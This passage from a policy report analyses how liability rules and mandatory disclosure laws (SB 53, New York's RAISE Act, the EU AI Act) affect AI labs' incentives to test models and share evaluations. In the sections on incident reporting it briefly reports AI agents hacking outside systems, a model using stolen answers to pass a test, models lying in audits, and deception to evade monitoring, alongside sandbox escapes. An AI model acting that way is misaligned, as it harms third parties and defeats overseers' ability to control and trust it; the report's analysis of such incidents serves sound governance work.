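| Harm from known dangers only | $0 | $2 million | $0.7 million | Do nothing |
| Harm from carelessness, including failure to test | $5 million | $2 million | $0.7 million | Test |

Under strict liability, the lab bears the whole cost of the harm, so its cheapest choice is also the cheapest for society. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed this problem in general terms. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, showed that strict liability leads companies to buy information about a risk whenever it is worth the price. If *p* is the chance of the danger, *H* the harm, *F* the cost of the fix and *T* the cost of the test, a strictly liable lab tests when

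*T* < (1 − *p*)*F* and *T* < *p*(*H* − *F*)

Testing costs less than fixing without a test if the left-hand condition holds, and less than doing nothing if the right-hand condition holds. In this example, the two limits on the test's cost are $1.8 million and $4.8 million, so the lab would pay up to the lower one, $1.8 million.

If a lab is liable only for dangers it knows about, it is better off not testing for them. It would refuse even a free evaluation suite, because testing would bring a 10% chance of having to make a $2 million repair, which costs $200,000 on average.

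Negligence law gives a lab reason to test if courts ask whether it should have found out more about the risks. If they ask only whether the lab acted reasonably given what it knew, ignorance is a good defense. American courts have often considered both questions in cases against manufacturers. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court expected manufacturers to have an expert's knowledge of their products and to test them. But punitive damages usually require proof that the defendant knew of a serious risk or deliberately ignored it. An American lab that didn't test may therefore have to compensate victims, while one that tested and ignored the result may owe punitive damages as well.

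Even strict liability may not give companies enough reason to test their products if victims cannot prove what injured them. The law professor Wendy Wagner made this argument about chemicals and medical products in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). A cancer patient who sues has to show that the product can cause the disease, which usually takes long and expensive studies. The manufacturer is best placed to do them, but if nobody does, the patient loses. Wagner proposed that if a manufacturer had not done basic safety testing, courts should presume its product caused the injury and let the manufacturer try to prove otherwise.

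In the example, if victims could prove their case only 10% of the time, not testing would cost a strictly liable lab $500,000 on average, which is less than the $700,000 cost of testing. The lab tests only if it expects to pay at least 14% of the time. Causation is often easier to prove with a chatbot than with a chemical because a transcript shows what the chatbot told the user. Causation is harder to prove if an unidentified attacker got help from a model, or if the only logs of an agent's actions belong to the lab.

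### Imperfect tests and labs that cannot pay

Real tests are imperfect, so suppose the $500,000 test misses the danger one time in five. Testing then costs a strictly liable lab $1.66 million on average, because the lab still has to pay for the harm caused by dangers the test missed. Under negligence, a lab that ran a reasonable test owes nothing for that harm, so testing costs it only $660,000.

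A test that missed half as many problems would save the strictly liable lab $480,000. It would cost the lab under negligence an extra $20,000, since that lab would find and fix more problems without lowering its legal bills. Negligence therefore encourages labs to use existing tests but gives them little reason to invent better ones, at least until courts start to expect them.

This is a serious limitation if nobody yet knows how to make AI agents reliably safe. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that an agent will harm outsiders. Under negligence, a lab that followed the best available practice could cause a large loss and owe nothing.

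Strict liability has its own limitation, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) includes it in an overview of the field. If a startup has only $5 million, doing nothing costs it at most $500,000 on average, because it would go bankrupt before paying the rest of the damages. The original, perfect test is worth running only if the startup has more than $7 million in assets. The largest labs could easily pay $50 million, but no lab could pay for a catastrophe that killed a million people.

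### How each rule affects the release of a test

Suppose the lab has already written the test and is deciding whether to release it. If the law punishes the lab only for dangers it knows about, the lab has a reason not to release the test, because any outsider could run it on the lab's model and send the lab the result. The lab would then know about any danger the test found and have to fix it. If outsiders were certain to find every danger, releasing the test would cost the lab $200,000 on average in repairs. Society would avoid $5 million of expected harm, but the lab would get none of that benefit.

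Strict liability gives the lab more reason to share. If outside researchers halved the test's misses, the lab would save $480,000 on each similar model, which might cover the cost of preparing the test for release. The lab also doesn't need to worry that a public test will raise the standard of care, since it has to pay for the harm whether or not it meets that standard.

Strict liability also makes the lab's own records less damaging. In the previous section's example, a lawsuit cost the lab $70 million instead of $20 million if the plaintiff had its test results. If strict liability made every suit cost $70 million, the lab's expected legal costs without a test would rise from $2 million to $7 million, but running the test would add nothing to them. Publishing the results would then add $1.4 million instead of $1.9 million. A lab could therefore share more under strict liability even if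 it had good reason to lobby against it. This effect is smaller if juries can add punitive damages for what the lab knew.

Negligence rules have mixed effects, because releasing a test changes what courts consider reasonable. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a small developer's model has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would cause $4 million of harm and cost $1 million to fix. If the developer has to write its own test for $500,000, testing and fixing any flaw would cost $600,000 on average to prevent an average of $400,000 of harm, so a court applying Hand's reasoning would not require it. If the developer can download the test and run it for $100,000, the average cost falls to $200,000, and skipping the test looks careless.

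A lab that already runs the test can benefit from this higher standard. Suppose the lab tests one model a year, at a cost of $400,000 for new scenarios and $100,000 for running them. The test misses one danger in five, which leaves $1 million of expected harm. If the lab releases it, there are three possible benefits:

- Three other labs join in writing the scenarios, and the four split the cost equally. The author saves $300,000.
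- Juries blame the author for a missed danger 20% of the time instead of 40%, because the whole industry now uses the test. That saves another $200,000.
- One of the three had not been testing. It now pays $100,000 for scenarios, $100,000 to run them and an average of $200,000 for repairs. If half of a competitor's loss becomes the author's gain, as with an α of 0.5 in the earlier model, this is worth $200,000 to the author.

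The total benefit is $700,000. But suppose the author also releases ten small updates a year that it wouldn't otherwise test. If courts now expect a test each time, the author pays another $1 million and ends up $300,000 worse off. With these numbers, releasing the test pays only if the author has fewer than seven such updates a year. If the other labs use the test but contribute no scenarios, the total benefit falls to $350,000, and the author loses money with four or more updates.

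A lab that shares a safety test gains most if it already tests everything and its competitors don't. It loses if it had planned to skip the test on cheap or experimental products, if its models fail more often than its competitors', or if outsiders turn the test into a much more expensive one that courts then expect labs to run. Large labs may also like that a $100,000 test burdens small competitors more. That could reduce competition, although the public also benefits when a careless competitor starts testing.

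Under negligence, labs might all prefer that nobody releases a good test, since each could then argue that no reasonable test was available. A single lab can undermine this defense by releasing its own test, and the lab with the best testing program is likely to gain the most from doing so.

### Existing American law and the case for relying on it

The Trump administration wants to rely on existing liability law rather than new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that nothing guarantees safety better than making AI's creators liable for their products (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. There are also few precedents on how careful a developer must be or how to divide responsibility between the developer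 and the business that uses the model (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

That uncertainty weakens the incentive to test. In the example, a lab whose lawyers estimated a 10% chance of having to pay would not test, while an equally selfish lab under the same law would test if its lawyers estimated 20%.

### Where the bills in Congress fit

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc reports that the draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

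The CLAIM Act is closest to strict liability. A lab expecting it to pass would have reason to test its agents, improve its tests and accept outside help with testing. The draft covers harm that agents cause, so it seems unlikely to affect a lab that only releases a red-team dataset or an interpretability library.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, are promoting a bill on AI agents that hack into other people's systems. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's plan would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Companies or users that deploy an agent to commit crimes would also face criminal penalties for hacking. Stanciuc instead describes the civil standard as liability for failing to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills. On October 1, Roll Call reported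 that Hawley had announced plans to introduce the bill, while Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reported that the senators had introduced it.

A lab's incentive to test depends heavily on whether the legal standard is "reckless" or "reasonable". A company is generally reckless if it knows of a serious danger, or knows facts that make the danger obvious, and goes ahead anyway. A lab that never measured its model's hacking skills could argue that it had no such knowledge. Under a reasonableness standard, a court could ask why the lab hadn't measured them, especially if a free test such as CyberSecEval was available. A recklessness standard could therefore discourage some of the testing that the senators want, unless courts decided that the danger was obvious without a test.

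At a Senate hearing on September 30, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, recommended requiring evaluations during development and while companies use models internally. Senator Richard Blumenthal supported another bill from Senator Josh Hawley, which would have the Department of Energy set up a program to test advanced AI. Required evaluations and a federal testing program would both make it harder for a lab to stay ignorant of its models' risks, whatever the liability rule. Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China.

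The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Democratic Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would apply product liability to AI systems in general. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the bill relies on liability to encourage safe design and doesn't prescribe particular steps for developers. Individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue. One way to win, according to the bill's text on Congress.wiki, is to show that the developer did not take reasonable care in designing the product.

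Other parts of the bill go beyond negligence. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, plaintiffs could argue that a design was "manifestly unreasonable", a term the bill does not define. A court could also infer that a design defect caused the harm, without proof of a specific defect, if such accidents ordinarily result from design defects and other causes don't fully explain this one. That inference would partly address Wagner's problem, because a lab could no longer count on its lack of test results to defeat the case.

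The AI LEAD Act could also affect the tools that labs share. Its definition of an AI system includes software that uses algorithms or machine learning to make or assist in decisions, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Petri's scores can help a company decide whether to launch a model, so a plaintiff could argue that Petri is a covered product, though the bill's drafters probably had chatbots and similar products in mind. An explicit exception for free testing tools would remove the doubt without weakening claims against companies that sell models.

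Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft bill would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against AI developers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. The draft would also override state AI regulations, so it could widen labs' liability while reducing the other rules they have to follow.

| Proposal | What makes a developer liable | Likely effect on testing |
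|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act | Harm from its agents, even if it took reasonable care | Encourages testing and better tests |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Reckless design, or a lack of reasonable limits on hacking skills | Weaker if the final standard is recklessness |
| AI LEAD Act | Mainly careless design and poor warnings, with some stricter claims | Encourages labs to run available tests |
| Blackburn's draft | Negligence, strict liability or broken warranties | Depends on which claims cover which harms |

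### Gabriel Weil's case for strong liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks American law requires too little of AI developers. In *Liability for AI Harms*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, he compares a lab to a driver who hits a pedestrian. A court asks whether the driver was careful, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have been safer. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether the lab skipped some "off the shelf" precaution but rarely whether it should have built such a powerful model at all.

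Each good test that a lab releases adds to the available precautions, which makes the negligence standard more demanding. But those precautions don't include solutions to problems that researchers haven't solved. Weil thinks product liability adds little because most claims about AI would concern its design, and courts would again ask whether a reasonable alternative existed.

Weil therefore favors strict liability for harm to third parties. He helped write state bills in Rhode Island and New York that apply when an AI system does something that would be a tort (a wrong that victims can sue over) if a person did it. The developer would be strictly liable if neither the user nor any business in between intended the harm or could reasonably have anticipated it. Weil is less concerned about customers, who can negotiate with the seller or choose another product. The Future of Life Institute (2026),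 a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, also proposes strict liability in a model state bill, but only for catastrophic harm. It argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when a few labs control the evidence.

Weil would use punitive damages after smaller accidents to deal with catastrophes too large for any lab to pay for. In a commentary for the research institute LawAI, Weil argues that nobody could enforce a judgment after such a catastrophe. Suppose an AI agent causes $10 million of damage, and such accidents have a one-in-1,000 chance of turning into a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss from the disaster is $100 million per accident. A court could add roughly that amount to the $10 million, so that the lab pays for the risk while it still can.

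This proposal could discourage some testing. Plaintiffs would want to use a lab's own tests for dangerous abilities to show that an accident might have been much worse, so thorough testing could provide evidence for a much larger award. A court could reduce this effect by drawing the same conclusion when a lab had not tested, or by ordering an independent test after the accident.

In an online discussion, Weil agreed that labs might work to eliminate small accidents that serve as warnings without doing much to prevent catastrophes. For example, a lab might train its model to avoid embarrassing but minor failures. He proposes awarding punitive damages only to the extent that the best ways of preventing the small accident would also have reduced the risk of a catastrophe. This is sensible in principle, but juries would have to judge how the two kinds of accident are connected, and experts may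 disagree about that.

### Dean Ball's doubts

Dean Ball, a policy writer and former White House adviser on AI, has proposed limiting or eliminating most tort liability for companies that develop foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build products. He would rely more on contracts. A hospital buying a model, for example, could require the seller to test it and pay for certain errors, so both sides would know their obligations before anything went wrong. Under tort liability, judges and juries would decide highly technical questions after the accident.

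Ball also doubts that Congress could limit liability to catastrophes. He expects lawyers to stretch the definition until it covers ordinary business problems, as he thinks they have done in other fields. He also cites empirical research that casts doubt on whether the threat of lawsuits makes companies take more precautions. If the threat doesn't, the incentives in the example may have little effect on what managers do.

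However, Ball does not reject liability altogether. In the essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he says its advocates "have a point" and asks whether individuals and small businesses should bear risks they don't understand. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) is his draft of a federal statute to "clarify and reinforce the common law as a means of AI governance". It would pair transparency requirements for advanced AI with a three-year period meant to prevent a patchwork of precautionary AI rules. He also favors protecting developers who meet outside safety standards.

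The best reply to Ball is that contracts do little for bystanders. If an agent run by one company breaks into another company's computers, the victim never agreed to any terms and had no chance to demand a test. Someone has to bear the loss, and the developer can usually do more than the victim to prevent another. Ball answers that people worried about AI safety focus too much on this kind of case. He also says contracts can help with some harms to third parties, and he accepts a role for other rules in catastrophes. But Roll Call notes that AI companies have now disclosed several incidents in which their models hacked outside companies and government websites. Harm to third parties is therefore no longer easy to dismiss as rare.

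Ball has a stronger argument about the courts. The theory favoring strict liability assumes that courts identify the cause of harm correctly and award about the right amount. If juries often blame the wrong company, a lab may pay for harm it could not have prevented, and more testing won't protect it. Weil can reply that his bills use familiar tort rules and cover only conduct that would be wrongful if a person did it. This limits which cases can succeed, but it doesn't help a jury decide whether the model's developer or its user caused the harm.

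Ball's approach would make sharing less risky, because a lab with little liability has less to fear from its test records or from releasing a tool. But the lab would also lose a reason to write good tests. In the example, a lab with no liability saves $700,000 by not testing, unless its customers demand a test or its reputation is at stake. Those customers may want to know whether the model gives correct drug doses, but they have less reason to pay for a test of whether it might attack a stranger.

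## What mandatory disclosure does to voluntary sharing

Liability usually matters after somebody gets hurt, but a disclosure rule makes a lab publish or report safety information even if its models have harmed nobody. California and the EU already have such rules, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. These rules make public some test results that a lab might have kept to itself. But a lab can only disclose what it has found out, so a duty to disclose may make it less willing to investigate.

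### How a duty to disclose can reduce testing

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, compared a law that forces companies to reveal what they know about their products' dangers with one that lets them keep quiet. Their model makes these assumptions:

- Each company sells a different product and doesn't know at first how much harm it causes. It can pay for a test that gives the answer, and the test costs some companies more than others.
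- A company that has a result can prove it to buyers.
- Buyers know how harmful such products tend to be. If a company says nothing, they cannot tell whether it skipped the test or is hiding a bad result.
- If disclosure is mandatory, the government can find out, at least some of the time, whether a company has a result.

Companies that are free to choose will publish good test results and hide bad ones. Buyers only partly distrust a company that publishes nothing, because it may never have run a test. A company with a bad result can therefore stay silent and pass for one that never tested. A duty to disclose removes that option, which makes testing less valuable to the company.

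Suppose, with invented numbers, that access to an AI model is worth $100 to each customer. The model has an 80% chance of causing the customer $20 of harm and a 20% chance of causing $140. The lab pays no compensation, so customers pay up to $100 minus the harm they expect. If they know that nobody has tested the model, they expect $44 of harm and pay $56. Suppose also that half of all labs test their models when disclosure is voluntary. Customers then expect an average of $60 of harm from the model of a lab that discloses no result, and pay $40.

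| Per customer | Mandatory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an untested model | $56 | $40 |
| Price after a good result | $80 | $80 |
| Price after a bad result | No sale | $40 |
| Average revenue with a test | $64 | $72 |
| **What the test is worth to the lab** | **$8** | **$32** |

A lab whose test costs $20 per customer would run it if disclosure were voluntary and skip it if disclosure were mandatory.

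That doesn't make voluntary disclosure better. A customer who buys a model with a hidden bad result pays $40, gets $100 of value and suffers $140 of harm, which leaves them $80 worse off. The additional good results don't help in this example, because customers would have bought an untested model anyway. Polinsky and Shavell find that voluntary disclosure can be better for society if good results persuade hesitant customers to buy, but they could not find a simple condition that predicts which rule is better.

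Liability changes the result only if it is strict. Under negligence, companies in the model take the required care and pay nothing for harm, so a duty to disclose discourages testing just as it does without liability. Under strict liability, buyers know they will be compensated, so they don't care about the test results and mandatory disclosure makes no difference.

Polinsky and Shavell's model leaves out the main reason a lab tests, which is to fix what it finds, because it assumes that a company chooses its precautions before it learns how dangerous the product is. If the lab in the example could remove the flaw for $10 per customer, it would do so and then advertise a safe AI model. The test would be worth $22 to the lab under either rule. Mandatory disclosure therefore mainly discourages tests for problems that a lab cannot fix cheaply. For AI, those may be the problems outsiders most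 need to know about.

The economic model also covers only harm to buyers. Customers have little reason to pay less for an AI system because it might attack a stranger's computers, so a report of that danger would affect regulators and juries more than sales. In the economic model, every company sells a different product, so one company's test is no use for judging another's. But outsiders can run a public evaluation suite on the AI system of a lab that discloses nothing. The lab then gains less by keeping quiet, so a released test can partly substitute for a disclosure rule.

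### When the law also requires the tests

Polinsky and Shavell point out that if the government could regulate testing perfectly, mandatory disclosure would be clearly desirable, since companies could no longer avoid finding bad results by not testing. But regulators know less than companies about which tests are worth running. American bicycle makers, for example, must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one, and they don't have to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is toxic.

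A duty to test can also require tests that cost more than they save. In the example, testing saves society an average of $8 per customer by preventing the sale of models that do more harm than good. Requiring every lab to run a $20 test would therefore waste money, unless the test also protected people other than customers.

A duty to report without a duty to test can instead discourage testing. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that if a lab has to report only what its risk assessments find, and the law sets no minimum for those assessments, the lab has a reason to skip them or do them less rigorously. The effect of each disclosure rule therefore depends on who decides what the lab has to test.

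### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). Most of its duties apply to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these companies to publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including how they use outside testers. When they launch a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, which they can include in a system card.

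SB 53 leaves the choice of tests to the lab. Analysts for the California State Assembly wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. A lab can be fined for breaking its own framework, so the law does contain a duty to test, but the lab decides how far that duty extends. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the power to check their claims. It lists how detailed the frameworks must be among the choices California still has to make.

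SB 53 also covers a narrow set of dangers. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A lab's tests for wrong drug doses or bad advice about self-harm would normally fall outside the law, although those are the tests that an injured customer's lawyers would most like to see.

The lab may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. The redactions protect secrets from competitors, but the retention rule ensures that a complete copy exists if a plaintiff later asks for it in discovery. About every three months, the lab must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment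 of the risks from using its models internally. The public cannot obtain these summaries under the state's public records law.

A lab can comply with SB 53 without releasing any tools, and it gets no credit if it does release them. The law only encourages disclosures that match or exceed the industry's best practices. It does make closed sharing easier, because its definition of deployment excludes giving outsiders a model mainly so that they can evaluate it. A lab can therefore let them test an unreleased model without first publishing a report.

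Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, one violation would cost at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has changed a great deal since the legislature passed it in June 2025. The governor signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so no lab has had to comply yet.

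The amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats much of California's wording, including the definition of catastrophic risk and the permitted redactions. It is stricter in a few places. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework, whereas California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations.

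New York also comes closest to regulating sharing itself. The office in charge may require labs to report or publish more, and the act's list of examples includes "sharing plans and protocols". The act doesn't define this phrase, which may refer only to sharing information after an incident. Even on a broader reading, the office could require a lab to disclose its plans for sharing, which is much less than requiring it to release a test.

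New York is already preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit on November 17, and the largest developers must register by January 1, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has enacted a similar law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

### What Europe requires

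The EU's AI Act contains the strongest duty to test. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, with standardized methods and tools that reflect the state of the art. A lab therefore cannot avoid bad results simply by writing an undemanding framework. The requirement also gives labs a reason to share, because if one lab's free test suite becomes the state of the art, its competitors may have to run it or explain why they use something else.

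Labs can follow the code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply. A lab that has signed the safety chapter sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model, detailing its evaluations and their results, but the public may get only a summary. The code's introduction notes the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, but a lab earns no formal credit for releasing a tool.

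The EU AI Act also requires labs to report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure (DLA Piper, 2025). The European Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should reassure labs' lawyers a little, though it doesn't stop a plaintiff from using the facts in the report.

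Fines under the AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. A company with €10 billion in revenue could owe up to €300 million.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Published overview | Published description "in detail" | Detailed report to the regulator |
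| Results | Published summaries | Published summaries | Detailed report to the regulator, sometimes a public summary |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days for cybersecurity breaches, 15 days for serious harm to health or property |
| Reusable tools | No duty to release | No duty to release | No duty to release |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of revenue |
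| Confidentiality | Redactions allowed; incident reports exempt from public records law | Same as California | Regulator protects trade secrets |
| Credit for releasing a tool | None | None | No formal credit |

The United States has no comparable federal law. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it matters to investors, and that every state requires notice when certain personal data leaks. But a lab that finds alarming behavior in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public if the behavior has not affected customers, investors or anyone's data.

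### Incidents that labs did not have to report

The Hugging Face break-in was an early test of the new rules. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

The threshold is high because of how the state laws define a critical safety incident. California, New York and Illinois all use the same four categories, and three of the categories require actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

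In July, when few details were public, Arnold and Llerena assessed the incident against the fourth category. OpenAI's agents had used stolen answers to complete a test, but nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide it. The incident probably met the condition that the test not be designed to provoke deception, since this one was designed to measure hacking skills. A materially higher risk of catastrophe seemed hardest to show, because nobody had been injured and the financial damage was limited. Arnold and Llerena observe that a regulator would often need the report to determine whether the incident had to be reported.

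A benefit of the exception for tests designed to elicit deception is that a lab can run Petri thousands of times without having to report to the state each time its model lies. If labs had to report every alarming transcript, they would have a reason to run gentler tests.

OpenAI notified the European authorities about the break-in. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the EU's rules covered it but may not cover future incidents. One problem is that a lab's duties start when it puts a model on the market. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible for the break-in was a research model it never released. It was even less clear whether the rules covered the wiki case, because nothing was stolen and nobody had shown measurable harm, but OpenAI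 reported it anyway.

OpenAI disclosed more than some of the rules clearly required, and California's attorney general then used the company's published findings against it. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than companies that don't cooperate. A mandatory rule can correct this by making secretive labs report too. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed before the break-in (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

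Some of the law's gaps resulted from a political choice. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, has called the narrower approach a mistake (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend broader incident reporting and consider mandatory checks by independent experts. The agencies had until November 16 (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

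GovAI wants labs to report near misses, as well as incidents that happen during training, testing and internal use. It would require independent investigations of the serious ones, specify what data labs must preserve, and ensure that the lessons reach the rest of the industry. Neither the EU nor the American states now guarantee that the lessons will be shared. California, for example, will publish only an annual summary without companies' names, starting in 2027.

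These changes would reveal more about each incident, but they could make labs more cautious about running the tests in which incidents happen. A lab that has to report every escape from a sandbox can reduce its reports by building a better sandbox or by running fewer dangerous tests. GovAI's proposal to try out safe harbors for candid, early reports might help, though a safe harbor that covered only the report would not reduce the burden of the investigation that followed.

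### Do required reports replace voluntary releases?

A disclosure rule could reduce voluntary sharing by taking up staff time, since the people who write the required reports are often the same people who would prepare a test for release. The lab may also gain less from releasing the test if its reports have already convinced customers and recruits that it takes safety seriously.

On the other hand, a lab that has to document a test for a regulator has already done some of the work of releasing it. In the earlier invented example, releasing the evaluation suite would leave the lab $200,000 worse off than keeping it private, after counting $300,000 in preparation costs. If the required paperwork covered $250,000 of that preparation, the lab would gain $50,000 by releasing the suite and would do so. But if the paperwork also reduced the gain in reputation and hiring by $100,000, the lab would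 lose $50,000 by releasing it.

How much work mandatory disclosure saves a lab that wants to share its tests depends on the rule. A summary of results, which is all California requires, saves very little, because the lab would still have to prepare the code and questions for release. The detailed reports sent to the EU's AI Office should save more. They might also make a lab think harder about whether its test works, since someone outside the lab will read how it was done.

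There is little evidence yet about which effect is larger. Anthropic added scenarios to the public Petri in the month SB 53 took effect, and has since published long audits of its models while keeping most of its scenarios private. It behaved much the same way before the law. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. For those labs, the law mainly required what they were already doing, so it would replace little voluntary work. The law may matter more later, if a lab under financial pressure would otherwise stop publishing.

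### What companies leave out of required reports

A lab can comply with a disclosure rule and still tell outsiders very little. SB 53 makes precise promises risky because it bans misleading statements and fines labs for departing from their frameworks. If a lab promises to run a named test 500 times before every launch and runs it only 400 times, it has broken its promise, but it would almost never break a promise to do "appropriate testing". The complaint against OpenAI over its safeguards for cybersecurity risk depended on this kind of wording.

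Both state laws protect statements that a lab makes in good faith and on reasonable grounds, which should help an honest lab that makes a mistake. But the protection covers only statements, so a lab that sincerely intended to run the test 500 times could still be fined for not doing so. Its lawyers will therefore prefer a framework with fewer numbers. New York's demand for detail gives labs a reason to include more, but nobody will know how much is enough until the state enforces it.

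The best evidence of what large companies omit from mandatory reports comes from social media. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish reports assessing the risks they create. Researchers at Georgetown University compared Meta's and TikTok's reports with internal documents that emerged in American lawsuits. They found a consistent gap between the companies' public safety claims and their internal data, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Verdicts Highlight the Role of Meta and YouTube’s Design in Harm*.

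According to the internal figures, often fewer than 2% of young users adopted safety tools such as screen-time limits and reminders to take a break. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not turn on the optional reminders. In 2023 it also found that an Instagram feature had recommended adult groomers to nearly 2 million minors in three months, and that 22% of these recommendations led to a request to follow. A parent or regulator who read only that a platform offered screen-time limits would not have known how few children used them.

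The comparison is imperfect. Plaintiffs' lawyers look for damaging documents, so the ones that emerge in court are not a fair sample of what a company knows. Platforms may also remove confidential material from the public versions of their European reports, so regulators may have seen more than the researchers did. Even so, the figures suggest that a general duty to report risks does not make the most useful numbers public.

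Meta kept measuring these dangers even though European law required it to report on them, which also complicates Polinsky and Shavell's prediction. One possible reason is that the duty was too loose to make the company disclose its worst results, so it could still learn them privately. A loose rule may do little to discourage testing, but outsiders then learn little from the tests. Requiring exact figures would give outsiders more information, but it would also give companies a stronger reason not to collect those figures.

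An outside reviewer can sometimes get around this problem by reading the evidence a lab will not publish. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that the company's models would sabotage people's work. In its published review, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but criticized parts of the argument. Readers could see where an informed outsider disagreed, even though they could not check all of the evidence themselves.

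SB 53 requires a lab to state how far outside evaluators took part in its assessments, but not to publish what they concluded. A lab could name METR as an evaluator and keep its criticisms private, unless METR had insisted on the right to publish them. Such a right makes a review more credible, but it also gives the lab a reason to show the reviewer less.

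## What happened to sharing when legal risk rose or fell

The earlier examples used invented numbers to show how lawsuits and disclosure rules might change a lab's incentives. Legal risks have actually changed for programmers, companies and doctors, and researchers have measured how some of them responded.

Researchers usually compare people affected by a lawsuit or new law with similar people who weren't. If programmers do 20% less work on the projects a lawsuit threatens and 5% less on other projects, the researchers attribute the 15-percentage-point difference to the lawsuit. They will be wrong if something else happened to the threatened projects at the same time.

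### Lawsuits over open-source software

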